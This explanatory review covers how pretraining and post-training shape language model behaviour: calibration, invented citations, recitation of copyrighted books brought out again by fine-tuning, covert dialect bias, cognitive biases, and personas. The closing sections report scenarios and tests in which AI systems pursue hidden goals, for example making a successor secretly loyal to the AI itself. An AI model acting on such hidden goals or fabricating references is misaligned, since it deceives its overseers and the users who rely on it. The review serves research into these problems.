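Penalties for wrong answers only work if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Pretraining encourages calibration, but training that rewards correct answers can undo it. Suppose a model's best candidate for a date has a 40% chance of being right. Pretraining's cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives that date a probability of 40%, but a right-or-wrong score is highest when the model gives that date every time. Training on the score therefore pushes the probability towards 100%, while the chance of being right stays at 40%.

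Experiments largely support the theory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration on the meaning of answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly but underconfident when they reasoned first. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version trained further with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory because DPO, unlike SFT, doesn't keep the cross-entropy loss.

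But SFT sometimes does harm. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both instruction tuning and RLHF make models overconfident, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format. A likely reason is that the example answers, written by people or models, include facts that the trained model hasn't learned, so they train it to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant information. Kalai and colleagues mention a study in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

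Conversation also inflates a model's confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user gives the same answer.

There are signs that post-training masks a model's uncertainty without removing it. BaseCal describes a method that corrects a post-trained model by adjusting one temperature setting until its probabilities match the base model's. Temperature can't change which of two answers is more probable. If the method improves calibration, the post-trained model must still give larger leads in probability to answers that are more likely to be correct, but those leads have become too large. Such large leads also made post-trained models harder to sway with a suggestion.

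### Invented references

The clearest 2026 figures on how post-training affects guessing come from made-up citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open models, a mix of base and post-trained checkpoints from three families, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some concerned things that don't exist. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training.

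Asking for citations made the difference much larger. Fabrication rose sharply in the post-trained models and fell in the three base models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, which reduced that difference to 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

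Naboulsi suspected that preference training rewards answers that look well supported, since checking references takes time. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of the citations favoured the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and this didn't happen. Instruction-following could explain the results equally well, because a post-trained model asked for references supplies some, while a base model may just continue the text.

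Post-training increased guessing in these open models. The figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that it can also reduce guessing when a developer trains a model to decline to answer. Testing whether the reward causes the fabrication would require training copies of the same model, some with a reward that checks whether each reference exists and others with a reward that doesn't.

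## Reciting training text word for word

A model that invents references may also recite, for example by writing out a page of a novel exactly as its author wrote it. Recitation goes beyond knowing what a work contains. An assistant that lists the neighbours in Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* is reciting only if it gives Gaiman's own sentences.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines three related terms. A model has memorized a text if there is some way to get a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text from the model. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy. Regurgitation means that the model produces one, whatever the user intended. A model can have memorized a text without reciting it, so post-training could mask recitation by making it rare while leaving memorization unchanged.

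### Why prediction rewards exact recall

Training pushes a model much harder towards storing a passage that appears on 10,000 pages than one that appears on a single page, because storing it lowers the loss on every copy. At 2.5 nats per token, about GPT-2's loss on human text, a model that has not stored a 100-token passage has a total loss of 250 nats each time the passage appears. A model that has stored it and gives each next token a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of only 1 nat. Consistent with this, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that models reproduced more of a book when it had more ratings on the readers' site Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

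Reciting a text passes the loss test for a pretraining-rewarded habit if the text recurs often enough. New web pages keep quoting famous novels, so a model that has memorized them also predicts held-out text better. A home address that appeared on one page will probably never appear on another, so memorizing it lowers the loss only on the training text, which is overfitting. Memorizing rare text can do just as much harm as memorizing common text, because private details are usually rare.

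Reciting a recent novel may infringe copyright, and reciting a person's address exposes them without their consent. But recitation is useful when people ask an assistant for the exact words of a statute, a software licence or a Shakespeare sonnet.

Because sampling is random, a model may recite a passage on one attempt and not on the next. If every token of a 100-token passage has the same probability, the chances are these:

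| Probability of each correct token | Whole passage in one attempt | Whole passage at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 37% | practically certain |

At 0.95, a single user would almost never see the passage, yet someone who tried 100 times would have nearly an even chance.

### Three assistants and 81 books

Liu and colleagues recount that Nasr and colleagues had already recovered short memorized passages from production models by training them further, which turned them back into plain text predictors. Liu and colleagues gave the model only descriptions of a book's plot, whereas most earlier studies of books gave it some of the book's own text to continue.

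The researchers chose 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and three production models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They divided the books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. Then they fine-tuned the models to reproduce each passage from its summary and the author's name, a task similar to those commercial writing tools perform. They tested the models on books left out of the fine-tuning, with 100 attempts per summary.

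Their main measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words, counting all attempts together. Runs that the summary contains don't count. Suppose a book consists of one 20-word sentence: "The old clock in the hall struck nine, and Anna put down her cup and went slowly up to bed." The summary reads "Anna put down her cup at nine and went to bed."

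| Attempt | Run shared with the book | Words counted |
|---|---|---|
| The old clock in the hall rang. | 6 words | 6 |
| Anna put down her cup and went slowly upstairs. | 8 words | 0, since five are in the summary and only three remain |
| She yawned and went slowly up to bed. | 6 words | 6 |

Coverage is 12 words out of 20, or 60%, although no attempt came close to reciting the sentence.

Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.36% of a book on average and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. It followed the plot in its own words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models covered an average of 48.5% of 51 books by 32 other authors. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

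| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *Twilight* | 9.9% | 85.9% | 20 words | 462 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 words | 17 words |
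| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

The last two rows show that coverage can be high with hardly any recitation. Across the 51 books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. The models therefore reproduced roughly 3% of an average book in runs of more than 50 words, though GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* that way. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that coverage exceeded 40% for 36 of the 51 books. That count is weak evidence of recitation, because *The Love Hypothesis* reached 43% without a single run of 20 words.

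### How much coverage arises by chance

Liu and colleagues measured chance matches in two ways. Comparing one book directly with an unrelated one gave a coverage of 0.9%. Comparing a book with the fine-tuned models' output for an unrelated one gave 11.1%, because 100 attempts per summary matched many ordinary phrases. GPT-4o's original 7.36% is below that second figure, so it is not evidence of recitation.

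For the fine-tuned models, 11.1% is probably too low a baseline. The summaries kept the characters' names and the order of events, and text about the same scene should share more phrases with a book than text about a different story. Novels published after the models' pretraining would have been a better control, since the models can't have memorized them, but all the test books were older. Without that control, coverage of 20 or 30% made up of short runs is hard to interpret. Long runs don't have this problem, because even if the summary made each token so easy to guess that its probability was 1/e (about 37%), the chance of producing 500 particular tokens in a row would be e^−500.

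### Could the fine-tuning have taught the text?

The long passages from other authors' books must have been in the models before fine-tuning, because Murakami's novels don't contain them and the summaries don't explain them. Summaries that shared more wording with the original passage led to hardly any more recitation, with correlations of less than 0.1 across 73,170 combinations of passage and model. Of the recited runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different passage from the one the summary described. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries produced the same passage.

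What the fine-tuning did supply is a readiness to use that wording. Liu and colleagues varied the training text to find out which kinds have this effect:

- When they paired five other training authors at random with test authors, coverage was almost the same as with Murakami (a correlation of 0.98).
- Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, brought out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as Murakami's did.
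- An equal number of machine-written stories as in the Murakami training raised coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

They conclude that the effect depends on fine-tuning with text the model already saw in pretraining. This may be because recalling a memorized page lowers the loss when that page is the correct answer to a training example, so the fine-tuning rewards recall. When the correct answer is a newly generated story, the model has nothing to recall and has to learn to compose.

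The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because machine-written stories differ from Woolf's prose in style as well as in novelty, and both comparisons used a single test book. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the model's pretraining would separate the two explanations. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, every prompt asked for a particular author's style, so it isn't known whether the fine-tuned models would recite training text without that request.

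The source of the memorized text is less certain. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest recited runs and didn't find 61% of them word for word. When they ignored punctuation and capital letters, the missing share fell to 26%. Some of those runs may be there too, since one passage they list as missing is in the collection but interrupted by formatting. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers trained on complete copies of the books, because 80 of the 81 appear in pirated collections. All three models also reproduced much the same books, with scores that correlated at 0.90 or higher, which suggests shared training text. Part of that agreement probably comes from ordinary phrases that any model would produce, since much of the coverage consists of short runs.

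### One model at three stages

The base versions of GPT-4o and Gemini are not public, so their results can't show that recitation was there before post-training suppressed it. Meta released both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues tested it at three stages:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base | up to 92.0% |
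| Instruction-tuned | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The longest stretch the base model recited was 2,680 words. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to roughly chance level for some books. Fine-tuning on Murakami restored most of it, even for two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

This is the clearest case of masking among the habits of real assistants. The model could not have relearned the books from Murakami's novels, so the test needs no control model like the one in the plot-twist experiment. It is less clear whether post-training left all of the memorized text intact, because the recovered coverage stayed below the base model's highest figure. Some text may have been lost, or the fine-tuning may have brought out only part of it.

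Developers also filter a model's output before the user sees it. Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, which lowered some of its scores. Such a filter can only hide the habit, since it doesn't change the network. Liu and colleagues doubt that better filters or stronger RLHF will solve the problem while copyrighted books remain in the pretraining text and customers can fine-tune the models.

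### Does a model that can recite a book contain a copy of it?

Developers have long denied that their models contain copies of their training text. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. The book study is strong evidence that this claim is not literally true, at least for the most heavily memorized books. It does not settle whether the law should treat what the weights hold as a copy.

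Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain why it matters whether a model contains a copy of a book. If it does, creating the model and downloading its weights are both acts of copying, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, might still excuse them. If the weights only hold information from which the model can assemble the book on request, the output may infringe copyright, but the model itself probably doesn't. Liu and colleagues add that a stored copy would expose a developer to lawsuits in every country where it distributes the model, regardless of where the training took place.

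Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and considered it irrelevant that the parameters store them as probabilities. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the legal exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data but not the training itself. OpenAI said it disagreed with the decision (Particle.news, *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics*).

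In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion and lost on this point. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes the judge's finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy". The same judgment found that early versions of Stable Diffusion often generated watermarks, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. But the court didn't have to weigh evidence of memorization, because the two sides had agreed that the weights hold no visual information from the training images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. So the ruling is a weak precedent for a language model that demonstrably recites its training text. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was due before the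 Court of Appeal in November 2026.

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training on books was fair use. Liu and colleagues note that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models reproduced their books, and argue that evidence of recitation could change such a ruling.

Legal scholars disagree about when a model should count as a copy of a work. Grimmelmann and Cooper argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will instead ask how easy the work is to extract, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits.

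Training an assistant not to recite may protect its developer if the legal status of the weights depends on how easily text can be extracted, but not if it depends on whether the text is stored. The Munich case didn't test this, because simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. For a book that GPT-4o recites only after further training, a court that considers ease of extraction would have to decide whether fine-tuning the model through OpenAI's own service counts as easy.

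## Social stereotypes and errors of judgment taken from human text

Language models pick up attitudes toward groups of people from many writers who describe those groups in the same ways, whereas a recited passage comes from one work. This bias can be overt, in what a model says about a group when asked about it by name, or covert, in how it treats people when the text only implies their group, for example through a first name or a dialect.

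A model can be biased against a group without showing it when asked about that group directly. For example, it may describe Black Americans very favorably when asked, but rate a job applicant lower for writing in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

### Why prediction rewards both

If pages that name a group often go on to repeat a stereotype about it, a model lowers its loss by making the stereotype more probable. To learn covert bias, the model must also use dialect as a cue. As an invented example, suppose writers who quote a speaker of African American English go on to call that person lazy 3% of the time, and writers who quote a speaker of Standard American English do so 1% of the time. If the two kinds of quotation are equally common, a model that ignores dialect should predict 2% for both. A model that distinguishes them has an average loss 0.003 nats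 lower on this prediction. Training favors even this small improvement wherever such a sentence occurs.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) cites evidence that much simpler programs, which only track which words occur together in ordinary text, also reproduce many of the biases that psychologists measure in people. The same kind of learning gives the word "cause" a negative connotation, because people write about causing damage more often than about causing happiness. A model needs to know such connotations to write natural English, so the mechanism that produces stereotypes is also useful.

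### One sentence in two dialects

Sociolinguists study prejudice about speech with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique for language models as matched guise probing.

One of their texts is a tweet that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Its Standard American English partner begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The two texts have the same meaning and the prompt never mentions race, so any difference comes from the dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 2,019 such pairs and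 on unpaired tweets.

The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English resembled the stereotypes about African Americans that Americans reported in a 1933 survey more closely than those reported in any later survey. The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations most associated with it, while psychologist, professor and economist were among those least associated with it.

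Hofmann and colleagues gave language models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

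### What human feedback changed

To see what preference training does to the bias, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five adjectives for each:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
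| Only dialect shown | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The overt adjectives improved significantly, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). The covert adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface and widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap widened because the overt adjectives improved. The comparison used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change in the covert adjectives, and the two releases may differ in more than human feedback.

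The gap between overt and covert stereotypes also appears in RoBERTa and T5, which were never trained on human feedback, so human feedback can't be its only source. Their overt stereotypes were more positive than any that psychologists had recorded in people, and their covert ones were more negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter openly racist pages out of the pretraining text and leave subtler prejudice in. If so, some models never learned much of the overt bias.

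### Newer models

The dialect effect has persisted in later models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 were less likely to label the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. They were also 77.4 points less likely to label the tone professional, but this gap is harder to interpret because the answers may reflect which style employers consider professional. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and the hireability result comes from only 15 pairs of texts.

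First names had the opposite effect on hiring. When the same biography carried a typically Black name instead of a white one, all 19 models were more likely to call the person hireable, by 3.1 points on average. But 18 of the 19 rated the person with the Black name as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average across all the models. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often, which is whether a Black name hurts an applicant's chances of being hired. A name implies race without stating it, as a dialect does, so post-training can affect some covert bias when developers know to look for it.

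Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets, each written in two dialects, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models' dialect bias was larger when they rated both versions together than when they rated each alone, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects.

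Kondapally and colleagues present this last result as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found less bias when the prompt explicitly named a race. But that prompt included no text to judge, so it invited a general statement about a group. A model given a labeled tweet still judges the tweet, and the label may simply make the dialect more noticeable.

### Word associations and thinking

Bai and colleagues developed a broader test of covert bias in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published as a journal article in 2025. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with qualities. A model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must write a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each word.

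The score is the share of career words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfectly stereotyped answer. If a model gives Ben three of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. Models with little bias on ordinary benchmarks showed significant bias for 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

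Apsel and Jones ran the test on those 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative of the four, because the same model ran with its thinking mode on and off. (The first row compares two different models, and Llama had only an instruction to think step by step.)

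Reasoning didn't weaken every kind of word association. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral verbs that usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning made no significant difference in any model. They suggest that while a model reasons, it may apply values from post-training, which cover stereotypes about people but not the associations of these verbs. Similarly, *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairings when prompted to reconsider them, so it could recognise the bias but hadn't used that knowledge while answering.

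### Doubts about the tests

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, such as deciding a murder case from a tweet, are artificial. Real decisions involve more evidence, which could weaken the effect of dialect. But they also often involve comparing candidates, and Kondapally and colleagues found more bias in comparisons.

The effects of dialect may also be small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used matched guise probing on ten open models in housing scenarios, such as choosing a tenant. As a baseline, they replaced the dialect texts with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. Dialect shifted the adjectives' probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as these preferences did.

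Abdullah and Orji argue that the pattern of the shifts in word probability matters more than their size, since models from several countries attached the same stereotypes to the same dialects. African American English made "shady" more probable, and Nigerian Pidgin made "corrupt" more probable. But Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" about 40% more probable in descriptions of a roommate, so at least some of the shift isn't a judgment about the speaker.

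They also cite evidence that bias in a model's probabilities is only weakly related to bias in its use. That is a problem for most matched guise results, though less for Törnberg's, which come from the models' actual answers. The word association test has a different weakness. Because it requires a choice between two names, a model may pair Ben with careers after detecting the pattern used to build the list. Apsel and Jones also point out that a model that scores lower after reasoning could still be biased in ways the test misses.

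### Framing, anchoring and a swap of training data

Human writing also contains systematic errors of judgment unrelated to social groups, which psychologists call cognitive biases. In the framing effect, people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number.

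Training a model to predict text plausibly teaches it anchoring, because in ordinary text a number in a question is often a clue to the answer. Someone who asks whether a budget share will exceed 74% usually has a reason to mention that number. A model that moves its estimate towards 74% will predict most such conversations better, but its estimate will be worse when the number is arbitrary.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether cognitive biases in assistants come from pretraining, the fine-tuning examples or chance. They used two base models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion), and two sets of fine-tuning examples, Tulu 2 and Flan. Each base model was normally paired with one of the sets, but the researchers trained all four combinations. They trained each combination three times, with a different random seed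 each time.

Swapping the fine-tuning sets between the two base models separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, which ordinary comparisons mix together. If a bias comes from the fine-tuning examples, the two models should become alike when trained on the same set, but if it comes from pretraining, each should keep its own pattern whichever set it gets. Differences between runs with the same base model and the same set can only be due to chance.

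Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases by asking each question with and without the misleading element. A score of 0 means that the element made no systematic difference, and a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. These are averages over the three runs:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
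| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Giving more weight to bad news | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing and anchoring biases depended on the base model. The third bias seems to depend on the fine-tuning examples, but chance had a large effect on it. The three runs of OLMo with Tulu 2 scored −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models fine-tuned on the same examples. Six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model.

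So pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two sets, but neither explained most of the pattern. The framing result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers saved computing by using LoRA instead of training all the parameters, and by using only a small sample of Flan. The published T5 model that trained on the full Flan set scored 0.44 on framing, higher than the published OLMo assistant's 0.35. More thorough fine-tuning may therefore reduce the difference between the base models or even reverse it. The design also can't show which aspect of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining text.

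Fine-tuning made most of these errors more visible instead of masking them. Itzhak and colleagues report the base models' scores on three measures. These were between −0.03 and 0.09, and fine-tuning moved most of them much further from zero. The researchers infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. The low scores are weak evidence for this, because the base models got only 28.6% and 23.0% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that can't answer a question will show no bias in its answers. All these models are small and old by current standards, so the results are little evidence of how strongly today's assistants anchor.

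### One hidden habit or two

Covert social bias is often described as overt bias that has been hidden. On that view, a single set of associations about a group produces both, and post-training blocks those associations only when the prompt names the group. Alternatively, the model may have learned two habits from different text. Post-training would then have suppressed the overt habit and left the covert one unchanged, because the reward did not depend on it. By the definitions used so far, the covert habit would not be masked, because nothing had made it rarer.

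The evidence on dialect suggests that overt and covert bias are two separate habits. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Kalluri, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers had ignored the covert bias or didn't know about it. Larger models also showed less overt bias and more covert bias than smaller ones, which is hard to explain if both reflect the strength of one set of associations.

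The Claude result suggests the opposite for word associations. Thinking lowered the bias without changing the parameters, which fits masking, as it did for error imitation.

Training a model directly against dialect bias may also hide the bias without removing it. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give the African American English version of a tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. The gap between the scores shrank for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but it didn't reliably shrink when the model rated them side by side.

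An experiment on a model's internal activity could help decide between the two readings. Researchers would find the activation direction that carries stereotypes when a prompt names a race, remove it, and repeat the dialect test. The dialect bias should shrink too if one set of associations drives both habits, and stay about the same if the habits are separate. A second test would fine-tune an assistant on unrelated text until its overt stereotypes returned, then check whether their adjectives matched those it had attached to the dialect all along. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models, including both base and instruction-tuned versions, but left comparing the two types for later work. That comparison would at least show whether post-training weakens covert bias, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged.

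## Acting like characters from the training text

Novels contain dialogue from villains as well as heroes, so a model that predicts novels well has to write both convincingly. This ability becomes a fault when the assistant starts to talk or act like the villain.

### One network, many speakers

A persona is a character that a language model can write, with its own style, beliefs and goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt was a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference.

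To write that, the network needed some representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. But the ambition is David's, and the same network can write a character with the opposite ambition in the next line. In this sense, a belief or goal is a trait of a persona. A goal of the network's own would influence the text whichever character was speaking.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022. The idea would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors".

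Imitation of characters from the training text would also explain why Claude Opus 4 filled in "making paperclips" when researchers began its reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. Making paperclips is the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded it. However, the prompt had already introduced the idea of a secret goal, so the result shows where the model got the example but is little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

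Other evidence fits less well, because it shows the assistant's preferences affecting what the model writes as the user. In one test, the user offers to flip a coin to decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, whereas its base model usually gave the two about equal probability.

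Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how much an assistant's persona explains its behaviour. On one view, the network only runs characters, much as an operating system runs programs. On the opposite view, it has alien goals of its own and merely plays the assistant. Training might also produce something in between, such as a simple mechanism that switches characters to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

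### The argument that stories make models misbehave

If an assistant draws on characters from its training text, the fictional machines in that text are a worry, since many of them lie to people or fight to stay switched on. The argument has four premises, and there is something to say against each:

1. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of dangerous AI. Nobody has a good figure for how many. One filter, described below, flagged 9.3% of a pretraining collection, but it also caught ordinary discussion of AI.
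2. Prediction teaches a model to expect such behaviour from any speaker that is an AI. But a good predictor also uses the rest of the context, so it should expect villainy in a thriller and not in a software manual.
3. Post-training tells the model that the assistant is an AI, so the assistant takes on this behaviour. But the assistant has other models to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that the assistant's internal representation lies close to those of helpful human professionals.
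4. Post-training fails to correct the behaviour in some of the settings where people use the model. If so, the gap in post-training is as much a cause as the stories are.

The most direct way to test the argument is to change what the pretraining text contains about AI.

### Pretraining with and without texts about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model got the ordinary text, and another got text from which a filter had removed most mentions of AI. For the other models, the researchers added machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and takes either the harmful option or the good one. These documents made up about 1% of the text when they were added throughout training.

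The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the percentage of harmful choices, so guessing gives 50%. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. These are the scores on the 2,671 questions that had matching documents:

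| Texts about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO, prompt says "AI assistant" | After SFT and DPO, prompt adds "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad-AI documents in mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad-AI documents in a last billion tokens | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
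| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good-AI documents in mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good-AI documents in a last billion tokens | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is the best-known result. The researchers had generated about 2,800 good-AI documents for each of these questions, so the training partly resembled studying for an exam. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 further questions for which they wrote no documents.

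Removing mentions of AI lowered the score from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But part of that difference may come from a preference for one answer position, which was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first one scores 50%. The scores of 67% and 74% are better evidence that models can learn harmful choices from text, because they are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

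Before post-training, the ordinary model and the model given good-AI documents throughout its earlier training were 36 points apart. Post-training narrowed the gap to 29 points, or 24 with the longer prompt. It also made all three models given good-AI documents somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in their post-training data, which mostly concerned users' harmful requests rather than an AI's own deception or pursuit of power.

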